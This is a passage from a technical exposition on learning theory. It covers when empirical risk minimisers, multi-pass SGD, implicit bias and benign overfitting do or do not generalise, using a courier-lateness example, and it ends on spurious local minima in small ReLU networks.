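The theorem also covers near-minimisers. With enough examples for a given ε, every θ whose empirical risk is within ε of θ*'s has an excess risk of at most 40ε. Statistical and optimisation error can therefore be separated again for general convex losses when n is much larger than d. But the constants are large. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 650,000 examples and guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.4.

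### When every near-minimiser fails

Feldman's problem has a good minimiser, the origin, as well as bad ones. Gradient descent started at the origin would stay there, because the loss is flat at that point. One might therefore hope that an optimiser rarely returns a bad minimiser.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a problem whose only minimiser predicts badly, but it needed exponentially many parameters, and some θ with negligibly larger empirical risk predicted well. Feldman asked whether a unique minimiser could fail when d is proportional to n. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that it can. For every n they construct a problem with d = 6n and a strongly convex loss, so the exact minimiser is unique. With probability at least ½, every θ with optimisation error up to order n^(−3/2) has excess risk above a fixed constant.

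The difficulty is to make the objective favour a missing direction, since which directions are missing depends on the sample. Adding random linear terms to the losses would not work, because linear terms obey the random-walk bound and cannot favour a different bad direction for every sample. Burla and Livni instead split θ into two blocks, θ_m and θ_c. A simplified version of their construction uses 2n² possible examples and 6n² parameters. The loss on example i has four parts:

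- the error-correcting-code version of Feldman's loss number i, applied to θ_c;
- minus entry i of θ_m;
- a term that links the blocks and is the same for every example;
- a small quadratic penalty.

The second part makes the empirical risk fall when the entries of θ_m that belong to training examples increase. At the minimum, θ_m is therefore a record of the training set. Let v_S be the vector with 1 for each example in a possible sample S and 0 elsewhere, and let w_S be the direction that S misses. The linking term is the positive part of

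max over S of [v_S·θ_m/(2n) − γ w_S·θ_c].

When γ is small enough, the S that attains the maximum is the real training set, because it best matches θ_m. The remaining term in θ_c is −γ w_S·θ_c, which decreases as θ_c moves towards the missing direction w_S, while Feldman's loss stays constant. The minimiser has θ_c = w_S/2, and a new example is likely to involve w_S.

The constant in the theorem is small. For a loss with G = B = 1, the proof gives a value below 0.0001, which exceeds 1/√n only when n is above 100 million, so the theorem describes how the error scales but doesn't predict its size for typical datasets.

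This result shows that the separation can fail in a strong sense. Bottou and Bousquet found that minimising very exactly can waste time, but here it can also make predictions worse. Every problem in this class has parameters that predict well and have an optimisation error of order n^(−1/2), but all parameters with an optimisation error of order n^(−3/2) or smaller may predict badly. As of February 2026, nobody knew whether there is a problem in which every near-minimiser predicts badly at a tolerance between these two orders.

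### One pass of SGD

SGD achieves an expected excess risk of order 1/√n on all these problems, provided it uses each example once. Start at θ₁ = 0. At step t, compute a gradient g_t of the loss on example z_t, move by −ηg_t, and return to the nearest point of the ball if the step left it. (Where the loss has a kink, g_t can be the slope of any tangent that stays below the loss.) Returning to the ball never increases the distance to θ*, so

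‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2ηg_t·(θ_t − θ*) + η²G².

By convexity, g_t·(θ_t − θ*) is at least ℓ(θ_t; z_t) − ℓ(θ*; z_t). Now take expectations. The parameters θ_t depend only on examples 1 to t − 1, so z_t is a fresh example for them and the expected value of ℓ(θ_t; z_t) is the expected population risk of θ_t. This gives

2η E[F(θ_t) − F(θ*)] ≤ E‖θ_t − θ*‖² − E‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² + η²G².

Sum over the n steps. The intermediate distances cancel, and the initial one is at most B². By convexity the average iterate θ̄ has a population risk no larger than the average of the iterates' risks, so

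E[F(θ̄)] − F(θ*) ≤ B²/(2ηn) + ηG²/2,

which equals BG/√n for η = B/(G√n). No method has a better worst-case rate.

The bound does not depend on the dimension. In the logistic regression example, with B = 10, G = 1 and a million deliveries, one pass guarantees an expected excess risk of at most 0.01. Minimising the empirical risk took thousands of passes and had a guarantee of 0.021.

The argument works directly with the population risk, so it requires neither uniform convergence nor a near-minimiser. One pass of SGD may not produce a near-minimiser. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) constructs a problem, with d of order n log n, where the optimisation error of one-pass SGD stays above a constant at the usual step size. The separation cannot explain why SGD predicts well there, because ρ alone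 makes the bound too large.

### Penalties and algorithmic stability

Minimising the empirical risk plus the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² also gives a rate of 1/√n. The proof uses algorithmic stability, the property that a training method's output changes little when one training example changes. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, call a method β-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the resulting model's loss on any example by at most β.

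Stability limits the gap between population and empirical risk. Let θ̂ be the output on the original sample and θ̂′ the output after a fresh example replaces z_i. For θ̂′, the old z_i is an unseen example, so the expected value of ℓ(θ̂′; z_i) equals the expected population risk. By stability this is within β of the expected value of ℓ(θ̂; z_i), which is a training loss. Averaging over i gives

E[F(θ̂) − F_n(θ̂)] ≤ β.

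It remains to find β for the penalised minimiser. Let P_n be the penalised objective on the original sample. On the modified sample, θ̂′ has at most as large an objective as θ̂, and the two objectives differ only in one loss out of n. Each of the two losses involved changes by at most G‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖ between the two outputs, so

P_n(θ̂′) − P_n(θ̂) ≤ (2G/n)‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖.

Strong convexity makes the left-hand side at least (λ/2)‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖². The distance between the outputs is therefore at most 4G/(λn), and β = 4G²/(λn). Since θ̂ minimises P_n, its empirical risk is at most F_n(θ*) + (λ/2)B². Putting these together,

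E[F(θ̂)] − F(θ*) ≤ (λ/2)B² + 4G²/(λn).

The best choice, λ = 2.83G/(B√n), gives 2.83BG/√n. Again d does not appear.

The penalty solves the blank-column problem by giving the firm a reason to leave a blank column at zero. A limit on the length of θ does not replace the penalty, because no fixed limit suits all possible true values. If all true values are 0, the limit has to shrink towards 0 to prevent errors in blank columns, but if one true value is 1, the limit has to allow a length of 1.

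This guarantee holds for the exact minimiser. If a point's objective is within ρ of the minimum, its risk can be higher by as much as G√(2ρ/λ), because strong convexity limits only its distance from θ̂. In the blank-column problem with n = 10⁶ and λ = 0.00283, setting a blank column to 0.1 instead of 0 raises P_n by 0.000014 but the population risk by 0.05. Keeping the extra risk below 0.001 requires ρ of about 10⁻⁹. Sridharan and colleagues showed that for linear predictors the extra risk grows only in proportion to ρ, so a tolerance of about 10⁻³ is enough.

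Stability applies more widely than uniform convergence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues proved in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting* that stability is necessary and sufficient for learning, even when minimising the empirical risk fails.

### Stability against speed

Fast optimisers must be less stable. The sum β + ρ bounds the expected excess risk, so its worst-case value must be at least the lowest excess risk any method can achieve. Chen and colleagues show that, for smooth convex losses, this minimum is c/√n for some constant c.

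Suppose an optimiser is stable with β = s(T)/n after T steps, and its convergence rate does not depend on n. If n is chosen so that s(T)/n equals half of c/√n, the optimisation error must be at least the other half, which is c²/(4s(T)). For gradient descent with a fixed step size on smooth losses, s(T) is proportional to T, so the optimisation error cannot shrink faster than 1/T in the worst case. Nesterov's momentum reaches an error of order 1/T², so its s(T) must grow at least as fast as T². A statistical guarantee based on stability therefore depends on which optimiser the firm uses, unlike one based on uniform convergence.

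For losses with kinks, gradient descent is also less stable. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, starts from an upper bound on the excess risk by Bassily and colleagues, which is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T + ηT/n.

The first term comes from incomplete optimisation. The other two come from instability, and the middle one, η√T, disappears when the loss is smooth. With the common choice η = 1/√T, the middle term equals 1 and the bound is useless. Livni proved that with that step size and up to about n^1.5 steps, gradient descent can have an excess risk of order d/n + 1/√n, as bad as the worst minimiser, so the problem is not a weakness of the analysis.

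For gradient descent to match SGD when d is at least of order n, both 1/(ηT) and η√T must be of order 1/√n. Their product, 1/√T, must then be of order 1/n, so gradient descent needs about n² steps, with η of order n^(−3/2). For a million examples, this means 10¹² steps that each use all the examples, compared with 10⁶ single-example steps for SGD.

Training for too long also does harm, even with tiny steps. Burla and Livni showed that when d = 6n and ηT is above √n, the excess risk can be of order √(ηT/n^1.5). The table compares this with the upper bound for n = 10⁶, ignoring constants and assuming steps small enough that η√T is negligible.

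| ηT | Optimisation error | Worst-case excess risk, at least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 1 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1 |

The best stopping point is near ηT = √n. Stopping early can determine whether the firm learns anything in this example, whereas in the least-squares example it could only reduce the excess risk somewhat.

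### A second pass can undo the first

The guarantee for SGD assumes that every example is fresh, so it no longer applies after the first pass over the data. Vansover-Hager and colleagues showed that, with the step size of order 1/√n that is optimal for one pass, the excess risk can rise to a constant by the end of the second pass. From then on, its worst case is of order 1/(ηT) + η√T, where η is the step size and T counts steps over all passes. An upper bound matches this except for an extra term ηT/n, which matters only after about n passes.

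Their construction again combines Feldman's loss with a way to record the training set. During the first pass the parameters hardly move, but they encode the examples seen so far. After a complete pass they encode the whole training set, which determines a missing direction, and later gradient steps move the parameters towards it. Such movement cannot happen during the first pass, because it would contradict the one-pass guarantee.

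Smaller steps reduce the excess risk but don't remove it. For a fixed number of passes, the best step size is about T^(−3/4), which gives a risk of order T^(−1/4) above the minimum. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.03 for two passes over a million examples, compared with 0.001 for one pass. Drawing examples at random with replacement has the same problem after about n log n steps, when the draws have probably included every example.

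### Worst cases and ordinary predictors

These lower bounds all use problems designed to make a method fail. Burla and Livni acknowledge that their result shows such a problem exists, not that typical problems behave this way. But they argue that the success of one-pass SGD and penalised minimisation still needs explaining, because the guarantees for those methods hold for every convex problem, even the worst ones. Their construction rules out the explanation that minimisers of convex objectives generally predict well.

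That reply justifies the theory but gives little practical reason to avoid a second pass. The constructions encode the training set in the parameters and use specially designed losses to turn that record into a bad prediction. The lower bounds for near-minimisers and for repeated passes also rely on losses with kinks, so they do not cover the logistic loss. The papers that prove these bounds leave the smooth case open.

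Much of the difficulty disappears for linear predictors with bounded weights, and the firm can run projected gradient descent for as long as it likes. Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022), in *Thinking Outside the Ball*, showed that projection is unnecessary if training stops early. About n steps of plain gradient descent achieve a rate of 1/√n, up to logarithms, whereas general convex losses require n² steps. They proved that the iterates stay close to a path that depends on the distribution but not on the sample. They then applied the random-walk bound to a small ball around that path, because a ball around the origin large enough to contain the iterates would have given a worse rate.

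Repeated passes of SGD are harder to analyse. If SGD draws examples with replacement, each draw is an independent sample from the training set, so the one-pass argument applies with F_n in place of F and bounds the expected optimisation error by B²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2. With B = G = r = 1, η = 1/√n and T = 2n, this is 0.75/√n, and adding the uniform bound gives an expected excess risk of at most 2.75/√n for a linear predictor. But most training in practice goes through the data in shuffled order, so later examples in a pass depend on earlier ones. Vansover-Hager and colleagues left open whether a second shuffled pass can cause the same rapid deterioration for linear predictors with bounded weights.

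## Data that a linear model fits perfectly, where minimisers disagree

The guarantees for linear predictors depended on keeping the weight vector short, through means such as a limit on its length, a penalty or early stopping. Without such a restriction, a linear model with more parameters than examples usually has infinitely many exact minimisers, which can make very different predictions.

### One example and two parameters

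Suppose the training data is a single example with features x = (1, 1) and outcome y = 1. Under the squared loss, the empirical risk is (1 − θ₁ − θ₂)², which is zero for every θ = (a, 1 − a). For a new input (1, 0), these parameters predict a, which can be any number.

Gradient descent from zero converges to (½, ½), because the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 1) and the two parameters therefore stay equal. If it starts at (3, 0) instead, it still moves only along (1, 1) and converges to (2, −1). This also solves the optimisation problem, but it predicts 2 for the new input instead of ½.

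Every gradient is a combination of the n training feature vectors, so training never changes the part of θ that is perpendicular to all of them. Paik and colleagues prove more generally that if the exact minimisers of a smooth convex objective form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set, gradient descent converges to the one nearest its starting point. Starting from zero, it finds the shortest parameter vector that fits the data, called the minimum-norm fit. This preference is an implicit bias of the algorithm, because nothing in the objective favours short vectors.

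Other algorithms have other biases. Change the features to x = (2, 1), keep y = 1, and start three methods at zero with small steps:

| Method | Limit | Quantity it makes smallest | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | Length | 0.4 |
| Changing only the parameter with the steepest slope | (0.5, 0) | Sum of absolute values | 0.5 |
| Moving every parameter by the same amount | (0.33, 0.33) | Largest absolute value | 0.33 |

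Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, point out that Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, is known to select the solution whose largest entry is smallest in various regimes. The answer to the statistical question therefore depends here on how the minimiser was obtained, although Bach and Chizat posed the question for a minimiser obtained "no matter how".

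### Separable data and the maximum margin

Under the logistic loss there may be no minimiser. Suppose the courier firm again wants to predict lateness, but has more features than deliveries. If its n feature vectors are linearly independent, it can solve θ·Φ(x_i) = y_i for every delivery, so the data are separable whatever the labels are. Doubling such a θ doubles every score and lowers every loss. Repeated doubling brings the empirical risk arbitrarily close to zero, but no θ reaches zero, so θ_n does not exist and the optimisation error ρ is F_n(θ̂).

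Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that under gradient descent the length of θ then grows without limit, while its direction converges to the one with the largest margin. The direction alone determines the predicted class. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, which is the smallest value of y_iθ·Φ(x_i)/‖θ‖ over the training set. A support vector machine finds the same direction if it has to classify every training example correctly.

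This happens because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks like e^(−yu) when yu is large. A training example with yu = 10 therefore has about 150 times as much effect on the parameters as one with yu = 15. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and each step moves the boundary away from them.

The convergence is very slow. Take two late deliveries with features (1, 0) and (0, 2), and use the loss e^(−yu), which behaves like the logistic loss for large scores but allows an exact calculation. The empirical risk is ½(e^(−θ₁) + e^(−2θ₂)). Let t be the step size times the number of steps. With very small steps from zero, gradient descent reaches

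θ₁ = log(1 + t/2) and θ₂ = ½ log(1 + 2t).

The maximum-margin direction is that of (1, ½), the shortest vector that gives both deliveries a score of at least 1.

| t | Empirical risk | Length of θ | Angle to the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 | 4.9° |
| 10⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 | 2.4° |
| 10¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 30 | 1.2° |

Increasing training time from a thousand to a million units divides the loss by a thousand but only halves the angle. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss falls as 1/t in general, while for almost every dataset the distance between the unit vectors in the two directions falls only as 1/log t.

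A small training loss is therefore a poor reason to stop training if the firm wants the maximum-margin classifier. A new delivery with features (1, −1.7) gets a score of −0.2 at t = 10³ and 0.8 at t = 10⁶, so the prediction changes from on time to late after the training loss has become tiny. The held-out loss can also mislead. If the maximum-margin classifier gets one held-out example wrong, the loss on that example grows like log t, and the average loss can rise while the number of mistakes falls. Soudry and colleagues saw this in an image classifier and recommend monitoring the held-out error rate instead.

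Part of the slowness comes from the gradient shrinking along with the loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines whether variable step sizes can help. Soudry and colleagues report that this follow-up achieves a rate of (log t)/√t for the exponential loss by normalising the gradient. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.014 after a million steps, compared with 0.072 for 1/log t. Changing the algorithm more drastically can change the limit. In a two-dimensional experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam classified every training example correctly but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

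### Stopping early when labels are noisy

A large margin on the training set is less valuable when some of the labels are wrong by chance. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies normally distributed features with labels drawn from a logistic model with parameters θ*. The labels are noisy enough that even θ* misclassifies a fixed fraction of new examples. When the dimension d is at least the sample size n, the training data are separable even though the population is not.

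If gradient descent runs forever on such data, its population risk under the logistic loss goes to infinity, because the maximum-margin direction misclassifies some new examples and the predicted probabilities of their wrong labels approach 1. The predicted probabilities also stay a fixed average distance from the true ones. If training stops at the right step, however, the excess risk goes to zero as n grows, for every problem of this kind.

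The proof applies the inequality for convex smooth objectives from the least-squares section, with θ* as the reference point. As long as θ_T fits the sample no better than θ* does, the inequality implies that ‖θ_T − θ*‖ is at most ‖θ*‖, so θ_T is at most twice as long as θ*. Stop at the first step where F_n(θ_T) ≤ F_n(θ*). A single small step adds little to the length, so the random-walk bound 2GBr/√n applies with B of about 2‖θ*‖. (If θ* has infinite length, which can happen with infinitely many features, the argument uses a truncated version of it.)

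The stopped predictor is not a near-minimiser. The empirical risk can get arbitrarily close to zero, but at this step it is still about F_n(θ*), which the noise keeps well above zero. The separated bound 2 sup|F − F_n| + ρ would therefore be useless. But θ_n can be left out of the decomposition altogether:

F(θ̂) − F(θ*) = [F(θ̂) − F_n(θ̂)] + [F_n(θ̂) − F_n(θ*)] + [F_n(θ*) − F(θ*)].

The middle bracket is at most zero at the stopping time, so only statistical error remains. The optimiser has to fit the sample as well as θ* does, but should not fit it much better.

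Since nobody knows θ*, Wu and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical rule.

Shrinking the final parameters would correct the overconfidence, but their direction can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues considered problems in which few directions carry signal and d is of order n log n. With high probability, the error rate of every classifier that separates the training data exceeds that of θ* by at least order 1/√(log n). Ignoring the constant, this is 0.38 for a thousand examples and 0.19 for a trillion. Reducing the excess error to a small ε with a separating classifier therefore takes a number of examples exponential in 1/ε², while early stopping needs only a polynomial number under weak conditions. An implicit bias towards a particular separating classifier can't avoid this problem, because the bound applies to all of them.

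The advice to monitor the error rate and ignore a rising loss does not always hold. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 parameters, Wu and colleagues found that both the logistic risk and the error rate on new data got worse once gradient descent began to fit the training data perfectly, so a rising held-out loss was a useful warning.

Alternatively, adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² restores a unique minimiser. For any convex smooth objective, Wu and colleagues show that the penalised solution with λ = 1/(ηT) is within 45 degrees of the iterate θ_T, and that θ_T is between 0.59 and 3.41 times as long as the penalised solution. They note that their risk bounds carry over to the penalised solution. On separable data, both solutions converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution, but on some datasets the distance between them grows without limit.

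### When fitting the noise is harmless

Under the squared loss, gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm fit, which can predict well even if the outcomes are noisy. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

Suppose the firm predicts delivery times from n = 1,000 records with noise variance σ² = 1. Ten useful features each have variance 1, and their true coefficients are equal, with Euclidean norm 1 as a vector. The firm also adds N = 100,000 independent junk features, unrelated to delivery times, each with variance s² = 10⁻⁴. A linear model can now fit every record exactly.

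Let θ_S be the coefficients of the useful features and z the list of n residuals that they leave. The junk weights have to reproduce z. Because N is much larger than n, the junk features of different deliveries form nearly perpendicular vectors, each with squared length of about Ns² = 10. The shortest junk weights that reproduce z therefore have a squared length of about ‖z‖²/(Ns²), and the minimum-norm fit minimises

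‖θ_S‖² + ‖z‖²/(Ns²).

Multiplying by Ns²/n gives the mean squared residual plus (Ns²/n)‖θ_S‖², which is the objective of ridge regression on the useful features alone, with λ = Ns²/n = 0.01. So the junk features act as a mild penalty that the firm never added.

The junk weights also fit the noise while adding little error on new deliveries. The residuals have a variance of about σ², so the junk weights have a squared length of about nσ²/(Ns²) = 100. They reproduce the whole noise term on a training delivery, but add an error with variance of only s² × 100 = nσ²/N = 0.01 on a new one. Estimating the ten useful coefficients adds another 10σ²/n = 0.01, for a total excess risk of about 0.02.

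This balance is easy to upset. With only 10,000 junk features, the error from stored noise rises to about 0.1. With 100,000 junk features of variance 1, λ becomes 100 and the useful coefficients shrink to about 1% of their true values.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found the general condition. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix, now taken over the population. Set aside the k largest. Two effective ranks measure how many directions the rest amount to:

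r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)²/Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

If N equal eigenvalues remain, both ranks equal N. If one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01 remain, r_k is 2 and R_k is about 4, because a single direction accounts for half the remaining variance.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Provided k* is a small enough fraction of n, the contribution of the noise to the expected excess risk is, up to constant factors,

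σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

This is both a lower and an upper bound. In the example, r_k is at most 20 until all ten useful features have been set aside, and then jumps to 100,000. So k* = 10 and R_{k*} = 100,000, which again gives the two contributions of 0.01. The upper bound also has a term for the distortion of the signal, which is of order ‖θ*‖²λ₁√(r₀/n) when r₀ is below n.

Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero. The total variance must be small compared with n, but there must be far more than n weak directions of similar strength. Having enough parameters to fit the data is not sufficient. Bartlett and colleagues note that when d = n and the eigenvalues are equal, the excess risk stays at least a constant multiple of the noise variance.

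These requirements are hard to meet together. For a fixed infinite sequence of eigenvalues proportional to 1/(k^α log^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. If the eigenvalues decay faster, too few directions remain to spread the noise over, and if they decay more slowly, their sum is infinite. The conditions are much less restrictive in a finite-dimensional space. There, the eigenvalues can decay exponentially if a small constant is added to p of them, where p is much larger than n. The sum of these constants must be much smaller than n, but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard the finite-dimensional case as more typical.

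The condition also depends on which fit the optimiser selects. For independent features, Barzilai and Shamir's conditions for the minimum-norm fit in the example amount to Ns² ≪ n ≪ N. For the fit whose largest coefficient is smallest in absolute value, they are N²s² ≪ n ≪ N, which fails here because N²s² is a million, far above n. The conditions are only sufficient, but if the features are normally distributed, the approximation behind them predicts that this second fit shrinks the useful coefficients to about a sixth of their true values. Its excess risk would be about 0.7, compared with 0.02 for the minimum-norm fit to the same data.

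The fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values can do worse still. Earlier work showed that it can overfit benignly when the features are normally distributed. But Barzilai and Shamir proved that with two-valued features, like scaled coin tosses, and suitable noise, its excess risk can grow at least as fast as σ² log n.

### A good classifier with no two-sided uniform bound

Bartlett and colleagues analyse one minimiser through its explicit formula. A uniform bound would be more flexible, since it would cover a whole set of predictors. But in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed a linear classification problem in which such bounds fail even for the smallest set that could be useful.

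The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A few features carry the signal 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other D features are normally distributed noise with variance 32/D each, so the noise in one example has a squared length of about 32. The learner starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase y times the score. The resulting weights are the sum of all y_iΦ(x_i), which is 2nu on the signal features and a sum of signed noise vectors on the rest.

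With n = 1,000 and D = 10⁶, the values of y times the score are roughly as follows.

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| Training | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training, with the noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier makes a mistake on about 0.004% of new examples. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every example of the training sample S, the classifier gets every example in the altered sample S′ wrong. Normally distributed noise is symmetric around zero, so S′ is exactly as likely as S.

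This makes a two-sided bound, which limits |F − F_n|, useless. Such a bound may exclude a set of unusual samples with total probability δ, but the set must be the same for every classifier. S and S′ each fall into this set with probability at most δ. If δ is at most ¼, there must be a pair in which neither is excluded and the classifier trained on S behaves as in the table. The bound must then hold for this classifier on S′, where its empirical error is 1 and its population error is nearly 0, so the bound must be at least nearly 1.

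The uniform deviation is therefore close to 1 even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent outputs, all of which predict well. Shrinking the class further would exclude possible results of training. The random-walk bound is also useless, because the weights have length about 6√n, which cancels the √n in 2GBr/√n.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that the argument does not apply to one-sided bounds. On S′ the empirical error is much higher than the population error, and a guarantee for unseen data only has to rule out a population error much higher than the empirical error. But proving a purely one-sided bound is difficult. For example, the coin-toss proof for logistic regression started with the one-sided deviation sup[F − F_n] but ended with the Rademacher complexity, which bounds the deviation in both directions and so cannot be small in this example.

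### Bounds for short predictors that fit exactly

The classifier trained on S does not fit S′, so the counterexample disappears if the bound covers only predictors with zero training error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proposed such bounds for regression in 2020, with the length of θ limited to B. They showed that in one noisy problem, such a bound can explain why the minimum-norm fit predicts well, but bounds that cover predictors regardless of training error cannot.

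Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with normally distributed features in general. Set aside a few directions with large variance, as in the analysis of benign overfitting, and let V be the total variance of the rest. With high probability, every θ that fits the data exactly and has length at most B, where B is at least ‖θ*‖, satisfies

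F(θ) ≤ (1 + γ)B²V/n.

The correction γ goes to zero if the number of directions set aside is small compared with n and the effective rank r_k of the rest is large. The proof uses a comparison theorem for normal random variables to replace the feature matrix with a pair of random vectors. This leaves, roughly, the condition F(θ) ≤ (h·θ)²/n, where h is a single random feature vector. Since h has length about √V, the right-hand side is at most about B²V/n.

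In the junk-feature example, V = 10. Koehler and colleagues also show that the minimum-norm fit is not much longer than ‖θ*‖ + σ√(n/V) = 1 + 10 = 11. Without the correction, the bound on the fit's population risk is 11² × 10/1,000 = 1.21. The direct calculation gave 1.02, of which 1 is unavoidable noise. But the proven constant in γ can be as large as 66, so the theorem formally applies only at much larger sample sizes.

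The factor in front of B²V/n has to approach 1 for the bound to show that the excess risk vanishes. An exact fit has an empirical risk of 0, but its population risk is at least σ². If the bound were twice as large, it would never fall below 2σ², however many records the firm collected. Earlier bounds for more general data had a large constant and logarithmic factors, so they could not show that the excess risk vanishes.

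The theorem restores part of the separation, because its guarantee holds for every sufficiently short exact fit, however training found it. If the signal term is negligible, an exact fit that is 10% longer than the shortest one has a population risk of at most about 1.21σ². The optimiser has to make the parameters short as well as fit the data, but finding the shortest exact fit is a convex problem, and the firm can check the solution using only its training data. A small ρ is not enough on its own for the guarantee. Koehler and colleagues left open what happens to short parameters that fit the data only approximately.

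In 2020, Negrea and co-workers instead applied uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate predictor, then proved separately that the minimum-norm fit has a similar risk. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the obvious surrogate sets all the noise weights to zero. Ordinary bounds work for this surrogate because it has very few parameters, but a two-sided uniform bound still cannot cover the classifier that training returns. Koehler and colleagues' theorem does not settle that example either, because it concerns regression with the squared loss.

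## A small neural network, where finding a minimiser is not guaranteed

The training problems in the last five sections were all convex, so an optimiser could always get close to the minimum, even if the result performed poorly on new data. Neural networks don't have this guarantee because they are non-linear in their parameters. With a small network, bounded weights and plenty of data, the statistical guarantee still holds, but the optimiser may never reach a near-minimiser.

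### Two parameters multiplied together

Recall the model h(x) = abx with a single training example, x = y = 1, whose squared loss (1 − ab)² is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at the origin. The gradient is

(−2b(1 − ab), −2a(1 − ab)),

which is zero at the origin too, although the model there predicts 0 for every input. A zero gradient therefore no longer proves that a point is a global minimum.

The origin is a saddle point. The loss is (1 − s²)² along the line a = b = s, where it falls as s moves away from 0, and (1 + s²)² along the line a = −b = s, where it rises. Gradient descent with small steps converges to the origin if it starts on the line a = −b. From any other starting point it eventually reaches a minimum, but it can spend a long time near the saddle. If it starts at a = b = 10⁻⁶ with η = 0.1, each step multiplies both parameters by about 1.2, so they need about 76 steps to grow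 to order 1. The gradient at this starting point has length 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the nearest minimiser is about 1.4 away. Multiplying these two numbers, as in the test for convex objectives, would give an upper bound of 4 × 10⁻⁶ on the optimisation error, but the true error is almost 1.

This problem is still easy in practice because a small random change to the parameters moves them off the bad line. Real networks can have bad points that a small change is not enough to escape.

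### Inactive neurons

A two-layer ReLU network with m neurons has the form

h(x) = Σ a_j max(0, w_j·x),

where the sum runs over the neurons, w_j holds the input weights of neuron j and a_j is its output weight. The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If w_j·x is negative, the neuron is inactive on that example. It outputs 0, and small changes to w_j make no difference.

If we replace abx in the example above with a·max(0, bx), then whenever b is negative, the prediction is 0, the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. The same is true at every nearby point, so half the plane consists of local minima with loss 1, and gradient descent that starts there never moves.

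Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, studied this problem for classifiers trained with the hinge loss. They fixed half the output weights at 1 and half at −1, and trained only the input weights. They proved that every linearly separable dataset has a local minimum with an average loss above ½. At that point, all the neurons are inactive on at least half the examples, and the network fits the rest well enough that their gradients are zero too.

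They also worked out how often training gets stuck on one simple dataset. Each of the n examples has a single nonzero feature, which no other example shares, and every label is 1. An example stays unfitted if all m/2 neurons with positive output weights start inactive on it. With a symmetric random start, this has probability 2^(−m/2). For n = 1,000 this gives:

| Width m | Chance of reaching a global minimum | Expected final loss |
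|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.001 |
| 40 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |

With ten neurons, training will almost certainly miss the global minimum, but only by about 0.03. For separating statistical error from optimisation error, the size of ρ matters more than whether training finds an exact minimiser.

Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU removes the problem. The leaky ReLU outputs αz instead of 0 when z is negative, with α between 0 and 1, so no neuron is ever completely inactive. The objective is still non-convex, but Brutzkus and colleagues proved that all its stationary points are global minima. Suppose w* is a linear classifier that separates the data. Moving the neurons with positive output weights along w*, and the others against it, raises the score of every positive example and lowers that of every negative one. This reduces the loss on any example the network has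 not yet fitted, so the gradient cannot be zero until the network has fitted every example. SGD reaches a global minimum after a number of updates that does not depend on the network's width. The starting point and the examples that triggered those updates determine the final network, so bounding the number of updates also bounds the network's error rate on new data.

### Bad minima that more data cannot remove

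Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found bad minima that do not depend on inactive neurons. They used a teacher–student problem, in which one network generates the outcomes and another learns to reproduce them. The teacher has m₀ neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. The inputs are normally distributed, there is no noise, and all output weights in both networks are fixed at 1. The student minimises half the expected squared error, which is a population risk. Any student with at least m₀ neurons can achieve zero risk by copying the teacher.

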